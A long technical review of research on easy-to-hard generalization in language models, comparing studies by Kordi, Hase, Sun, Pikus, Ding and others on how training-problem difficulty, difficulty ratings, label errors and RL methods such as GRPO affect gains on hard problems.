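On ARC, neither easy nor hard training helped on other bins, so the result can't show that easy questions are a poor substitute for hard ones. Hase and colleagues did find that easy examples raised Llama-2-70b's scores on ARC's hard sets by 7 to 12 points. But Llama-2-70b hadn't been trained to follow instructions, so the examples may have shown it the question format, which Qwen2.5 14B Instruct probably already handled well.

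Training can also lower scores for reasons unrelated to difficulty. On MATH, training on the dataset's own solutions or final answers made all the models significantly worse. Kordi and colleagues therefore replaced those solutions with correct ones sampled from Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, taking 16 samples per problem and then 32 more with worked examples in the prompt. Problems that the sampling model never solved presumably kept their original solutions. Those problems would mostly be in the hardest bins, so the hard training sets may have contained more of the solutions that made models worse.

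The limit of 256 tokens (roughly 190 words) on each answer may also have distorted the results. If the limit applied to the mathematics problems, an untrained model might have run out of space before reaching its final answer, especially on problems with long solutions. Learning to write shorter solutions would then raise its score even if its reasoning hadn't improved.

Results on the smaller datasets are also noisy, and the researchers used only one random seed. If training changed whether the model was right on 10% of the test questions, with gains and losses equally likely, the measured gain would have a standard deviation of 2.8 points on a GSM8K bin and 3.6 on a MuSR bin, but only 0.9 on an MMLU-Pro bin. A difference of 3 points between two GSM8K results could therefore easily be chance. Kordi and colleagues left two datasets out of their main results because their bins had fewer than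 55 questions and the models didn't seem to learn from them, but MuSR's bins aren't much larger. The overall trend is unlikely to be chance, since it was broadly similar across all seven models.

### No score for training on the hardest bin

Kordi and colleagues left out the results for training and testing on the same bin because the training and test questions would have been identical. This was the right decision, but it means the study has no hard-to-hard ceiling from which to calculate SGR.

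A 1-point gain on bin 9 from training on bin 0 can reflect weak or strong generalization, depending on how much training on other bin 9 questions would have raised the score. SGR is 83% if that training would have raised it by 1.2 points, and 10% if it would have raised it by 10 points. The study can't distinguish these cases.

A low ceiling is quite plausible for problems that models rarely solve. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) trained two small Qwen2.5 models by rewarding correct answers, then grouped MATH problems by how many times the untrained model had solved them in repeated attempts. Success rates rose significantly on problems it had solved 17 to 128 times, but hardly at all on those it had solved at most four times, even when those problems were used in training. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, reinforcement learning didn't reliably improve small models on the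 hardest GSM8K and MATH problems, and training only on easier problems worked as well as training on the full dataset at every level of difficulty. Kordi and colleagues used a different training method, so the ceilings in their experiments could differ. Still, these results are a reason not to attribute every small gain on hard problems to easy training data.

For MMLU-Pro, training on half of bin 9 and testing on the other half, with about 600 questions in each, could have provided a ceiling. For the other datasets, the score on bin 9 after training on bin 8 could serve as a rough ceiling. That score would probably be a little too low, which would make SGR a little too high.

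The models have little room to improve on the easy bins. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) reports that the 14-billion-parameter base model scored 90.2% on GSM8K. If half of its errors were in bin 9, it would score about 51% there and 95% on the other nine bins together. Training could then raise the score on those nine bins by at most about 5 points, but could lower it by far more. The same model had more room to improve on BBH, where it scored 78.2%, and MMLU-Pro, where it scored 51.2%. The instruction-tuned version that Kordi and colleagues trained may have had somewhat different baselines.

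These differences in room affect how to read the results. Kordi and colleagues present them in grids with a row for each training bin and a column for each test bin, and they describe easy-to-hard generalization as a decline along a row. But along a row, the test questions also get harder as they get further from the training bin. If training on any bin raised the score by 6 points on bin 5 and by 1 point on bin 9, the gain would fall along the row even though the choice of training questions made no difference.

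Comparing results within a column avoids this, because only the training bin changes. The largest gains still cluster around the diagonal, where training and test difficulty are closest. The gap between them therefore probably matters, at least on datasets such as MMLU-Pro, where the bins are large and the baseline leaves room to improve.

### How far to trust the ratings

Difficulty scores computed from random subsets of the models gave rankings with correlations of at least 0.998. This shows that the scores are reliable, in that another sample of the same kinds of models would give almost the same bins, but not that they are valid, meaning that they measure only difficulty. A question with a wrong recorded answer will get a high difficulty score from every subset, so label errors raise the correlations.

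Random subsets also contain the same families of models. Many entries on the leaderboard are variants of a few base models, so 4,000 entries provide far fewer than 4,000 independent measurements of a question's difficulty. If the entries were independent, the standard error of a question's success rate would be at most 0.8 percentage points. If they came from 40 families whose members always gave the same answers, it could be as high as 7.9 points. Comparing ratings from Llama variants alone with ratings from Qwen variants alone would be a harder test than comparing random subsets.

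In a second check, two Qwen3 models that hadn't contributed to the ratings, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, also scored lower on the harder bins. This shows that much of what makes these questions hard is common to different models, but that could include misconceptions and label errors. Qwen3 is the successor to Qwen2.5, so a less closely related model would have made the check more convincing. Because the researchers tested the Qwen3 models without training them, the check doesn't show how well training generalizes.

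The evaluated models may have been among those used to compute the difficulty ratings, since Kordi and colleagues collected results for every model on the leaderboard and mention no exclusions. There was probably no overlap for ARC and GSM8K, because only the leaderboard's first edition used those datasets, and it closed in mid-2024, before the release of the models trained in the study. Overlap is possible for the other four datasets, but one model among 4,354 would barely affect the ratings.

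Relatives of the evaluated model could have more influence. If 500 of those 4,354 raters came from the evaluated model's family, and all missed a question because of a quirk of that family, they could lower the question's success rate by up to 11 percentage points. The question might then move to a harder bin, and the evaluated model would probably miss it too. Phang and colleagues found that filtering with a close relative of a model lowered that model's rank by several places. The effect should be weaker here because no single family supplies all the ratings.

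### Label errors in the hardest GSM8K bin

Kordi and colleagues also looked for label errors in the hardest GSM8K bin and found five among roughly 132 problems. If models never match the wrong recorded answers, these errors lower the highest possible score on the bin by 3.8 percentage points and shrink any gain by about 4% of its size, which is far too little to hide substantial generalization.

Vendrow and colleagues at MIT were more worried about benchmarks in general. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, an independent audit, they revised examples from fifteen popular benchmarks and described label errors as pervasive. They tried to remove ambiguous questions as well as wrong answers, so their standard was stricter than counting only mislabelled problems. An audit of the hardest bin could also miss many ambiguous questions. If half of the models interpret a question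 one way and half the other, its success rate will be around 50%, and it may end up in a middle bin.

Even if the hardest GSM8K bin, bin 9, had fifteen bad problems, three times as many as Kordi and colleagues found, the effect on testing would be modest. Those problems would make up 11% of the bin and reduce a 5-point gain to about 4.4 points. They could matter more in training, because a model trained on bin 9 would learn from fifteen wrong answers, which could make hard-to-easy generalization look worse than it is.

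The low count for GSM8K also doesn't show that counts are low for other datasets. In one study, all 37 models got the same 160 MMLU-Pro questions wrong. If all 160 fell in the hardest bin, they would make up 13% of it, though some of them may be sound.

Label errors don't account for all failures on easy questions. After cleaning the benchmarks, Vendrow and colleagues still found that the frontier models of early 2025 failed some elementary mathematics word problems.

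### Weak agreement with human measures

Kordi and colleagues compared their ratings with the kinds of human difficulty measures that Hase and colleagues used. Most rank correlations were between −0.3 and 0.3. The table lists the correlations they highlight for the six main datasets.

| Dataset | Human measure | Correlation with model difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | number of steps | 0.49 |
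| BBH | question length | 0.42 |
| MATH | number of steps | −0.08 |
| MATH | answer length | 0.56 (disputed by the appendix) |
| MMLU-Pro | answer length | −0.28 |
| MuSR | answer length | −0.13 |

The paper is inconsistent about answer length on MATH. The main text gives its correlation as 0.56, the highest in the study, but the appendix lists only GSM8K steps and BBH question length as moderately positive and describes the correlations for answer length as consistently negative. A correlation of 0.56 would also be surprising when the one for steps is −0.08, because solutions with more steps are usually longer. The GSM8K figure is the same in both places, so it is safer to rely on.

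The MATH figures also cover a narrow range of problems, because the leaderboard uses only Level 5, the hardest. A correlation shrinks when one of the measures varies less. For example, if steps and model difficulty had a correlation of 0.5 across all levels, and the number of steps varied only 40% as much within Level 5, the correlation there would be about 0.2. The narrower range wouldn't make the correlation negative, but the way problems are selected for Level 5 might. A problem with a short solution probably reached Level 5 because it needs an unusual idea, whereas one with a long solution may be there only because of its length. Within Level 5, problems with short solutions could then be slightly harder for models.

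Kordi and colleagues conclude that different questions are difficult for models and for people. Llama 3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and Mixtral 8x7B all missed the third-grade question about pushing a rolling ball, which is in ARC's hardest bin. All three correctly answered the eighth-grade question about dams and the postgraduate question about depositing thin films, which are in the easiest bins of their datasets. The thin-film question is easier than its postgraduate label suggests, though, because a reader can guess the correct option, the one about short, intense pulses, from the method's name, "High Power Impulse Magnetron Sputtering".

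Small technicalities can also put a question in the hardest bin. One high-school question in MMLU-Pro asks for the minimum sample size for an opinion poll. The standard formula gives 1,536.64, and the options include both 1,536 and 1,537. Rounding down gives the wrong answer, but a person with a calculator could easily label the question correctly. The scoring method may explain why the rolling-ball question appears difficult. The standard version of ARC in the software that Kordi and colleagues used compares the probabilities a model assigns to the wording of each answer, without asking it to choose from a list. Even a model that can correctly predict that the ball speeds up might assign a higher probability to another answer's wording.

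The researchers chose these examples to illustrate disagreement, so the examples don't show how common it is. The low correlations don't show that either, because none of the human measures in the comparison records how many people answered a question correctly. The correlations could therefore be low even if people and models failed on many of the same questions.

Model-derived difficulty still differs from difficulty measured by human test results, though. In a study by Li and colleagues, described in The Decoder, most models easily answered the US medical licensing exam questions that people failed most often. Li and colleagues also asked the models to estimate difficulty, and even the combined estimates of the 14 best had a correlation of only about 0.66 with human difficulty ratings. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* reports a related problem with a large reading and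 writing test.

In that 2026 study, GPT-4.1's ratings matched the difficulty levels from the test data best, scoring 0.578 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. The newer GPT-5.4 tended to rate questions as easier than they were. Asking a model how hard a question is for people differs from counting how many models fail it, but neither is a dependable substitute for human results.

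### Finer bins or a different source of difficulty

Kordi and colleagues suggest three reasons why their results differ from those of Hase and colleagues: they computed difficulty from models, they used ten bins instead of two or three groups, and they covered a wider range of tasks. They didn't change these one at a time, so their experiment can't show how much each contributed.

A rough calculation can compare the first two, assuming that human and model difficulty follow a joint normal distribution. The table gives the distance in model difficulty between the easy and hard groups, in standard deviations, for two group sizes. The correlation of 0.14 is the highest that Hase and colleagues found on ARC between their model measure and any human measure, and 0.49 is the correlation for GSM8K steps.

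| Measure used to choose the groups | Easiest and hardest 30% | Easiest and hardest 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human measure, correlation 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Human measure, correlation 0.49 | 1.14 | 1.72 |
| Model difficulty itself | 2.32 | 3.51 |

Using 10% groups instead of 30% groups makes the distance about one and a half times as large. Using model difficulty instead of the human measure makes it about twice as large if the correlation is 0.49, and seven times as large if it is 0.14. So the source of difficulty probably matters more than the smaller groups, especially on ARC.

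But easy training can still work when the distance in model difficulty is large. Hase and colleagues also compared the easiest and hardest 30% of ARC questions by model difficulty, and SGR was still 0.79 to 0.84. Some of the disagreement must come from other differences between the studies, such as the evaluated models, the training methods and the use of SGR instead of the gain over the baseline. The decline can also persist when difficulty comes from people. Ding and colleagues found that training worked best at similar difficulty on datasets that included human-rated contest problems and chess puzzles.

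Questions in different human difficulty groups can be equally hard for models, which Kordi and colleagues regard as a flaw. It is a flaw if the aim is to learn how models generalize from what they find easy to what they find hard. But the overlap could be helpful if the aim is to learn whether people can supervise models on problems they can't label, because some of those problems may be no harder for a model than the ones people can label. Researchers could measure how much the source of difficulty matters by sorting the same questions into ten bins twice, once by human success rate and once by model success rate, and training the same models on both sets of bins.

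## Reinforcement learning with human levels and with the model's own success rate

Two studies of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its better attempts, measured difficulty differently, so their seemingly opposite findings about which problems to train on can both be right. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, used difficulty levels that people had assigned and got better results from easy problems than from hard ones. Pikus and colleagues used the model's own success rate and found the hardest problems most useful. Their hard problems include grade-school word problems that Sun and colleagues would probably have classed as easy.

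### Training on levels 1 to 3, testing on levels 4 and 5

Sun and colleagues trained on levels 1 to 3 of the MATH competition problems and counted levels 4 and 5 as hard. They tested on MATH500, a sample of 500 problems that earlier researchers had set aside. Their scores imply that about 262 of these are hard. People had therefore fixed the hard set before the experiment, and no model's failures influenced it.

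They first fine-tuned Llemma-7b, a model specialised in mathematics, to imitate correct worked solutions. It solved 12.2% of the hard set after training on easy problems and 13.0% after training on hard problems, a difference of two problems. With a second collection of worked solutions, the scores were 14.9% and 15.3%. Training on easy problems worked nearly as well as training on hard ones, but every version of the model failed at least 84% of the hard set.

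To raise those scores without using answers to hard problems, they trained a reward model, a second model that judges solutions, on easy problems only. They then used it to score attempts at hard problems.

### Why a judge may carry over better than a solver

A solver has to get every step right. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, independently, it completes 73% of three-step solutions but only 35% of ten-step ones. A judge only has to score correct solutions higher than wrong ones, and many steps in a long solution look like steps in a short one.

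One of the level 5 problems shows how this works. A robot takes 2.5 hours to travel a kilometre and 90 seconds to travel down a hallway, and the question is how long the hallway is. The answer is 10 metres. Of the solver's many attempts, 139 gave 36, which comes from dividing 90 by 2.5 and so mixing seconds with hours, and 99 gave 10. A majority vote would choose 36. In weighted voting, each attempt counts for as much as the reward model's score for it, and the totals were 11.3 for 36 and 23.7 for 10. A judge could learn to spot mixed units from much easier problems. (Most adults could also label this problem correctly, so even level 5 contains problems that people can supervise.)

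With this kind of re-ranking over 1,024 attempts per problem, a 34-billion-parameter model scored 52.5% on all of MATH500. A plain majority vote over 256 attempts scored between 43% and 46%, depending on the training solutions. Because the numbers of attempts differ, the reward model may not account for the whole gap. Sun and colleagues report that its advantage over majority voting was larger on the harder levels.

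Re-ranking can't help unless the solver produces at least one correct attempt. In a test on programming problems, Sun and colleagues trained both models on introductory problems only. On interview-level problems, having the judge choose the best of 16 attempts raised the larger solver's score from 3.3% to 10.7%, and about 18% of the problems had at least one correct attempt among the 16. On the 100 competition problems, the number solved rose from zero to three, and about eight had a correct attempt for the judge to choose.

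### Small gains on the hard problems

Sun and colleagues also used the reward model in reinforcement learning. The table gives results for Llemma-7b, which they first fine-tuned on easy problems and then trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method.

| Further training | Easy problems | Hard problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 28.2% | 12.2% |
| Easy problems, with their answers | 42.0% | 14.1% |
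| All problems, with easy answers and the reward model | 45.4% | 14.9% |
| Hard problems, with their answers | 34.0% | 9.2% |
| All problems, with all answers | 42.0% | 10.7% |

The best method gained 17 points on the easy problems and 2.7 points, or seven problems, on the hard ones. Only two of those seven came from adding hard questions and the reward model to ordinary training on easy answers. Each hard-set score has a standard error of about 2 points, so the gains on the hard problems could be noise. The study's best overall result for reinforcement learning, 34.0% on MATH500, also came mainly from gains on easy problems. The easy score rose from 44.1% to 53.8%, and the hard score rose from 14.9% to 16.0%.

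The reward model didn't always help on hard problems, either. With iterative DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse attempts, adding hard questions for the reward model to score lowered the hard-set result from 16.0% to 10.7%. The evidence that a reward model trained on easy problems carries over to hard ones is therefore stronger for re-ranking than for reinforcement learning.

Training on hard problems with correct answers left the model worse at hard problems than it had been at the start. One likely cause is that the starting model solved only about one hard problem in eight, so it rarely earned a reward. This drop makes SGR meaningless here. With the fine-tuned model as the baseline, easy training gained 1.9 points and hard training lost 3.0, so SGR is −0.63 even though easy training did better. Sun and colleagues avoided measures of this kind because models trained only on easy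 problems sometimes beat those trained on every level.

They also picked the best version of each model by its accuracy on 500 validation problems from all five levels, so the answers to some hard problems probably had a small influence on the results.

### The hardest tenth by the model's own success rate

Pikus and colleagues studied which problems to train on when a budget covers only a tenth of the training pool. They had the model attempt each GSM8K training problem five times and each object-swapping puzzle ten times. They then formed four training sets, each a tenth of the pool: the problems with the lowest success rates, those with the highest, those near the middle, and a random sample. A tenth of the pool was about 747 problems for GSM8K but only 12 for the puzzles. Every run had 1,000 training steps, with one problem and eight attempts per step.

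The table gives the gains over the untrained model in percentage points.

| Test | Model | Easiest tenth | Random tenth | Hardest tenth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
| GSM8K | Phi-4 | 14.9 | 36.2 | 37.3 |
| Puzzles | Qwen3-4B | 0.8 | −1.6 | 13.6 |
| Puzzles | Qwen3-14B | 3.2 | 12.5 | 22.4 |
| Puzzles | Phi-4 | 29.6 | 28.8 | 32.8 |

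The hardest tenth of the examples gave the best results every time. On GSM8K, though, it beat a random tenth by only 1 to 5 points, so the bigger finding there is that the easiest tenth was a poor choice. The paper's abstract gives gains of up to 47%, but the largest gain in its results is 40.3 points, for Llama 3.1 8B.

The gains on GSM8K are suspiciously large. A model that gains 39.4 points can't have scored above 60.6% before, yet the base version of Qwen2.5 14B, an older model of the same size, scored 90.2%. The untrained models may have lost many points because the marking program couldn't find their answers or because the answers were cut off. *POPE* (2026), another study of reinforcement learning on hard problems, warns that cutting off long answers can make easy problems look hard. If either happened here, the "hardest" problems were partly those on which the model's answers were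 too long or badly laid out. Training on those problems would correct the length and layout, but training on the easiest tenth would not, because the model's answers there were already marked correct.

The selection rule also requires labels for the whole pool, because nobody can compute a success rate without knowing the right answers. Yet Pikus and colleagues describe the pool as unlabelled and recommend their rule for deciding which problems to pay people to label. A supervisor who can't label hard problems couldn't apply the rule.

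### Why GRPO learns nothing from a problem the model never solves

Pikus and colleagues trained with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which compares a model's attempts at the same problem with one another. Each attempt gets a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. Its advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is its reward minus the group's average:

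advantage = reward − average reward of the group

If two of eight attempts are correct, the average is 0.25. The correct attempts get an advantage of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. If all eight are correct, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is 0. The model then learns nothing from the problem in that step, though a penalty that keeps it close to its original version can still change it.

For a problem that the model solves with probability p, the chance that eight attempts disagree is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

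| Success rate | Chance of a mixed group |
| --- | --- |
| 0% or 100% | 0% |
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 0.8% |
| 1% or 99% | 7.7% |
| 10% or 90% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% |

By this formula, a problem that the model solves 1% of the time is as useless as one that it solves 99% of the time. Hard problems have the advantage because training raises success rates, which soon moves an easy problem out of the useful range but moves a fairly hard one through the middle of it. Pikus and colleagues counted how often groups were mixed during training. When Qwen3-4B trained on the hardest tenth of GSM8K, groups were mixed on 34% of steps, compared with 4% for the easiest tenth. Llama 3.1 8B, which started out weaker, had mixed groups on 21% of steps even with the easiest tenth. Its gains from the two sets were similar, at 36.5 points for the easiest tenth and 40.3 for the hardest.

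"Hard" in this study therefore means that the model often fails but sometimes succeeds. Measuring success with only five attempts helps put such problems in the hardest tenth, because a model that solves a problem 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing all five. Some problems the model never solved in five attempts are therefore well within the useful range.

Labels of this kind are unstable. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) tried to list the MATH problems that a small model solves at most 10% of the time. They measured agreement between two such lists as the number of problems on both divided by the number on at least one. With 8 to 16 attempts per problem, agreement was 0.63 to 0.73, and they project that reaching 0.90 would take 242 attempts per problem. They also examined 218 problems that a published rule had excluded because the model earned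 no reward on them in at least one training run. In a later evaluation with 128 attempts per problem, the model solved 116 of them at least once.

### Choosing what to train on and choosing what to test on

Unstable labels do little harm when they are used only to choose the training set. Pikus and colleagues tested every version of a model on the same problems, and the failures used to sort the training pool had no effect on the test baseline. If the success rates had been pure noise, all four training sets would have been random samples and their scores about equal. Noise in the selection therefore hides differences between training sets but can't create them. When failures are used to choose the test problems instead, noise alone can produce an apparent gain through regression to the mean.

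The test sets were the GSM8K test problems, a random half of the 250 puzzles, and AIME 2025-I, a mathematics competition paper. Pikus and colleagues didn't use their models' failures to choose any of them. The puzzles come from BBH, whose tasks were chosen because older models did poorly on them, but that process selected whole tasks rather than individual puzzles.

The only hard test is the competition exam, which has 15 questions. With eight attempts at each, Qwen3-4B solved five before training, five after training on the easiest tenth of problems, and six after training on the hardest tenth. Pikus and colleagues conclude that training on the hardest problems generalizes better to harder ones, but their evidence is a difference of one question. Their main results measure progress on ordinary grade-school problems and puzzles, so they provide very little evidence about easy-to-hard generalization.

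Selecting training problems by failure can still become circular if researchers later report progress on those same problems. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) defines hard problems as those that a model fails in all 64 attempts. Training on them directly with GRPO brought little or no improvement, as the formula predicts, so the method trains on easier reformulations. To measure how many of the original problems the model can solve afterwards, researchers would need to compare it with a fresh run of the untrained model, as Xu and colleagues did.

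### When training difficulty hardly matters

The advantage of training on hard problems may come more from GRPO than from the problems themselves. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (Li, Kong and colleagues, 2026) studied on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes a solution and a teacher model assesses it word by word. Training encourages words to which the teacher assigns a higher probability than the student does. The student can learn from every attempt, right or wrong, without a known correct answer.

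The teacher tried each problem in a large mathematics collection four times. One training set held 25,000 problems that it solved every time, a second held 25,000 that it never solved, and a third was a random sample. All three led to nearly the same final accuracy. A second comparison, between grade-school problems from GSM8K and problems rated above 8 out of 9 for difficulty in DeepMath-103K, gave average results less than 2 points apart. Difficulty made little difference, whether it was measured by the teacher's success rate or by a dataset's ratings.

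The student's own success rate also mattered little. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 9.6% on BeyondAIME, a set of very hard competition-style problems. It scored 14.7% whether it trained only on problems it had failed in all four attempts or only on problems it had solved in all four. The usual formula gives an SGR of 1. The tests were public benchmarks that existed before training, and the student's failures played no part in choosing them.

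This is a fair test of whether training difficulty matters, but it doesn't show that people could supervise only the easy problems. The supervision came from a teacher that was already better at hard problems than the student. A training set full of the teacher's failures probably contains many label errors. One reason it did no harm may be that this method never uses the recorded answers.

### Problems that the base model never solves

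Several studies from 2026 test whether reinforcement learning can train a model to solve problems that the original model could not. The answer depends on how the problems are chosen.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) contains a clear example of choosing problems after seeing the results. The researchers selected eight problems that the original model and its trained version had failed in all 16 attempts, but that a third method, RL-REPLACE, had solved at least once. RL-REPLACE's accuracy on these problems was 9.4% in the attempts used for selection, but 3.6% with 256 samples. The researchers note this bias and don't count the eight problems as evidence that the method goes beyond what the trained model can reach.

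*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) also uses the original model's failures to define the hardest test problems, so the model's baseline on them is zero by construction. Training only on hard problems steadily raised the share of these that the model solved at least once in 128 attempts. Luck could explain an initial jump when the model was retested, but not a continued rise during training, so at least part of the gain is probably real. Training on easy problems reduced the share of all test problems solved within 128 attempts.

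In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided the selection problem by defining difficulty with a formula. Their small model had to reduce a string of letters to a single letter by applying replacement rules. At level 1, the standard solution fits within the model's limit of 256 tokens, and each further level needs one more step. They trained the model on levels 1 to 3 and tested it on 16 new problems at each of levels 1 to 5.

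Before this training, the model solved none of the 32 problems at levels 4 and 5, even with 1,024 attempts at each. Afterwards, it could reliably solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts. It had learned to merge steps, which saved space. For example, if one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", the model could turn "bae" straight into "a". The researchers had chosen the hard problems before training, without looking at which ones the model failed, so the zero baseline did not result from how they were selected.

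However, not all the training problems were easy. Two fifths came from levels 2 and 3, where the original model solved only three and one of the 16 test problems, respectively, in 1,024 attempts. The difficulty also comes from a limit on answer length. A longer limit would make the same problems easier for the model, and a person with the list of rules could check any solution step by step.

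## Difficulty from human success rates, solve times and counted steps

Researchers can keep a model's failures from determining which problems count as hard by using people's results instead, or by building problems to a known size. Ding and colleagues collected human results on a large scale for Easy2Hard-Bench, published in 2024 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Three of its six datasets have human ratings, and the other three have ratings from models that the researchers chose for their agreement with people.

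### Ratings from contests, programming and chess

The human-rated datasets hold 3,975 problems from American mathematics contests, 7,663 from the programming contest website Codeforces, and 76,763 chess puzzles from Lichess. For the mathematics contests, Ding and colleagues started from the percentage of entrants who solved each problem. For programming and chess, they used Glicko-2, a refinement of the Elo system that also tracks each rating's uncertainty. They then put all the ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. A question about two people frosting cupcakes gets 0.13, and one about the integers in a 16-by-16 table gets 0.78.

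They kept only chess puzzles that a single move solves, so each rating covers the same task the model is given. In the chess experiment by Burns and colleagues, the ratings covered whole sequences of moves, but the models had to find only the first move.

The match is looser in mathematics. Several of the contests are multiple choice, so students can try each option or guess. Ding and colleagues removed the options before giving the problems to models, so some problems may be harder for the models than the students' results suggest.

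Success rates also depend on who entered. Suppose half the entrants solve a problem in a contest for younger pupils, and half solve another problem in an elite tournament. If the tournament's entrants are 3 units more able on the Rasch scale, the second problem is 3 units harder despite the equal success rates, and only about 5% of the younger pupils would solve it. To compare contests, Ding and colleagues used the difficulty levels that users of a contest-mathematics website assign to each contest, and assumed that entrants at each level are equally able from year to year. An experiment that trained on the easiest contests and tested on the hardest would depend heavily on those levels, which are partly a matter of opinion.

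Memorisation is another risk. Measuring a success rate requires many people to have tried the problem, and such problems tend to be on the web with their solutions. Ding and colleagues took their problems from public pages, so a model may recall some answers from pretraining, which would push SGR towards 1.

Ding and colleagues tested six leading models of 2024 and found that accuracy usually fell as the difficulty ratings rose, which they took as support for the ratings. On the human-rated datasets, this decline is informative because models don't necessarily fail on the problems that students fail. Claude 3 Opus even did better on more complex chess puzzles. On the model-rated datasets, the decline is much weaker support, since it could occur just because the tested models fail on the same problems as the models used to rate them.

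### Models chosen to agree with people

Ding and colleagues had no human results for GSM8K, ARC and WinoGrande, so they took answers from the Open LLM Leaderboard and fitted a version of the Rasch model with a term for guessing:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Here c is the chance of getting the question right by guessing. If c is 0.25, even a model far too weak for the question has about a 25% chance of getting it right.

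For each dataset, a greedy search (one that makes the best available change at each step) looked for a subset of the leaderboard's models whose average accuracy ranked the questions as closely as possible to the way people did. Kordi and colleagues call the resulting difficulty ratings human-aligned, in contrast to their own.

The human judgements came from a survey of 50 students. For each dataset, each student saw ten pairs of questions and picked the question in each pair that would be harder for an average high-school graduate, without having to solve either. Five students judged each pair, which gave 100 majority votes per dataset. The final ratings agreed with these votes on 94% of the GSM8K pairs, 74% of the ARC pairs and 73% of the WinoGrande pairs. Random ratings would agree on about 50%.

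Ding and colleagues describe only one such survey, so they seem to have used the same votes to choose the models and to check the result, which is double dipping again, this time with human data. Suppose 1,000 unrelated rankings each truly agree with people on 60% of pairs. On a sample of 100 pairs, their scores would vary with a standard deviation of about 5 points, and the best would reach about 76% by luck. The effect is weaker for real models because they rank questions similarly, though the search could also combine models, which strengthens it. The agreement on ARC and WinoGrande could therefore be much lower on new pairs, but luck on this scale can't account for the 94% on GSM8K.

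The choice of pairs also raised agreement, since the percentages cover only fairly clear cases. The survey used only pairs whose leaderboard accuracy differed by more than 10 points, and the researchers then ignored pairs whose ratings were too close to separate reliably.

So the survey provides little independent evidence that the ratings match human difficulty, except on GSM8K. Ding and colleagues could have chosen the models with half of the questionnaires and measured agreement on the other half. The ratings also still depend on models. The survey influenced which models' failures counted, but a question with a wrong recorded answer would still be rated as hard.

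They also asked GPT-4 Turbo to rate 2,000 pairs from each dataset. They report in the main text that its rankings didn't match people's well on ARC and WinoGrande, but in the appendix they write that it behaved much as people did. This comparison doesn't settle whether it was reasonable for Burns and colleagues to use GPT-4's rankings as a rough guide to human difficulty.

### Training at seven levels of difficulty

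Ding and colleagues also trained models on problems of different difficulty. They sorted the training problems into seven groups by difficulty and drew a random mixture of the same size. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on contest mathematics, with about 372 problems per group, and on GSM8K, with about 120. For chess, they used a small GPT-2 model already trained on a million Lichess games. They tested every version on separate problems across the whole range of difficulty and subtracted the score of the version trained on the mixture.

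In all three datasets, training helped most on test problems similar in difficulty to the training problems. In mathematics, training on harder problems gave much worse results than training on the mixture. In chess, the benefit extended over a wider range of difficulty.

The ratings for contest mathematics and chess come from people, so selection by model failure can't have produced the pattern there. This supports Kordi and colleagues, who found a similar pattern with model-derived ratings. But Ding and colleagues show these results only as heat maps, without the numbers, and they interpolated the colours between the seven training levels. The test sets were also small. A seventh of the 359 GSM8K test problems is about 51, and a score of 50% on that many problems has a standard error of 7 points. For a seventh of the 1,000 contest problems, the corresponding error is about 4 points.

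Because the training and test problems were separate, this design gives a hard-to-hard ceiling, which the experiment by Kordi and colleagues lacked. Calculating SGR also requires the untrained model's score, which is missing. Suppose that on the hardest problems the easy-trained model scores 4 points below the mixture-trained one, and the hard-trained model scores 1 point below it. If the untrained model is 9 points below, SGR is 5/8, or 63%. If it is 5 points below, SGR is 1/4, or 25%.

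### Reading difficulty from a model's activations

Two studies used Easy2Hard-Bench to test whether language models represent how hard a problem is for humans or how hard it is for the model itself. Both applied linear probes to the model's internal activations after it had read a problem and before it wrote anything. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these activations, with the weights fitted to predict some property of the input.

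In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) fitted probes to 60 models, using 500 problems from each dataset. The best probes' predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with human ratings of contest problems and 0.81 with human ratings of Codeforces problems, but only 0.58 with model-derived ratings of GSM8K problems. They conclude that models represent how hard problems are for people better than how hard they are for models.

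That comparison changes the dataset along with the source of the ratings. Contest problems run from arithmetic for young pupils to nearly olympiad level, while GSM8K covers a much narrower range, which lowers the correlation. The GSM8K ratings may also be noisier, which would lower it further because no probe can predict the noise in a rating. On the scale from 0 to 1, the uncertainties are 0.11 and 0.30 for two GSM8K problems that Ding and colleagues give as examples, and between 0.02 and 0.09 for four contest problems.

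Lugoloobi and Russell also followed Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B through reinforcement learning. The probes for contest ratings stayed the same or improved, while those for GSM8K ratings got worse by up to half in the early and middle layers. Lugoloobi and Russell suggest that model-derived ratings become misaligned as models improve. This was one training run of one small model, and the two kinds of rating again come from different datasets.

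Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, removed that confusion by predicting both the human rating of each contest problem and the model's own success rate on it over repeated attempts. They also tried to predict both from the words in the problem, without activations. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, has three settings for how much it reasons before answering. The table gives the rank correlations.

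| Model | Human rating, from activations | Human rating, from words | Own success rate, from activations | Own success rate, from words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
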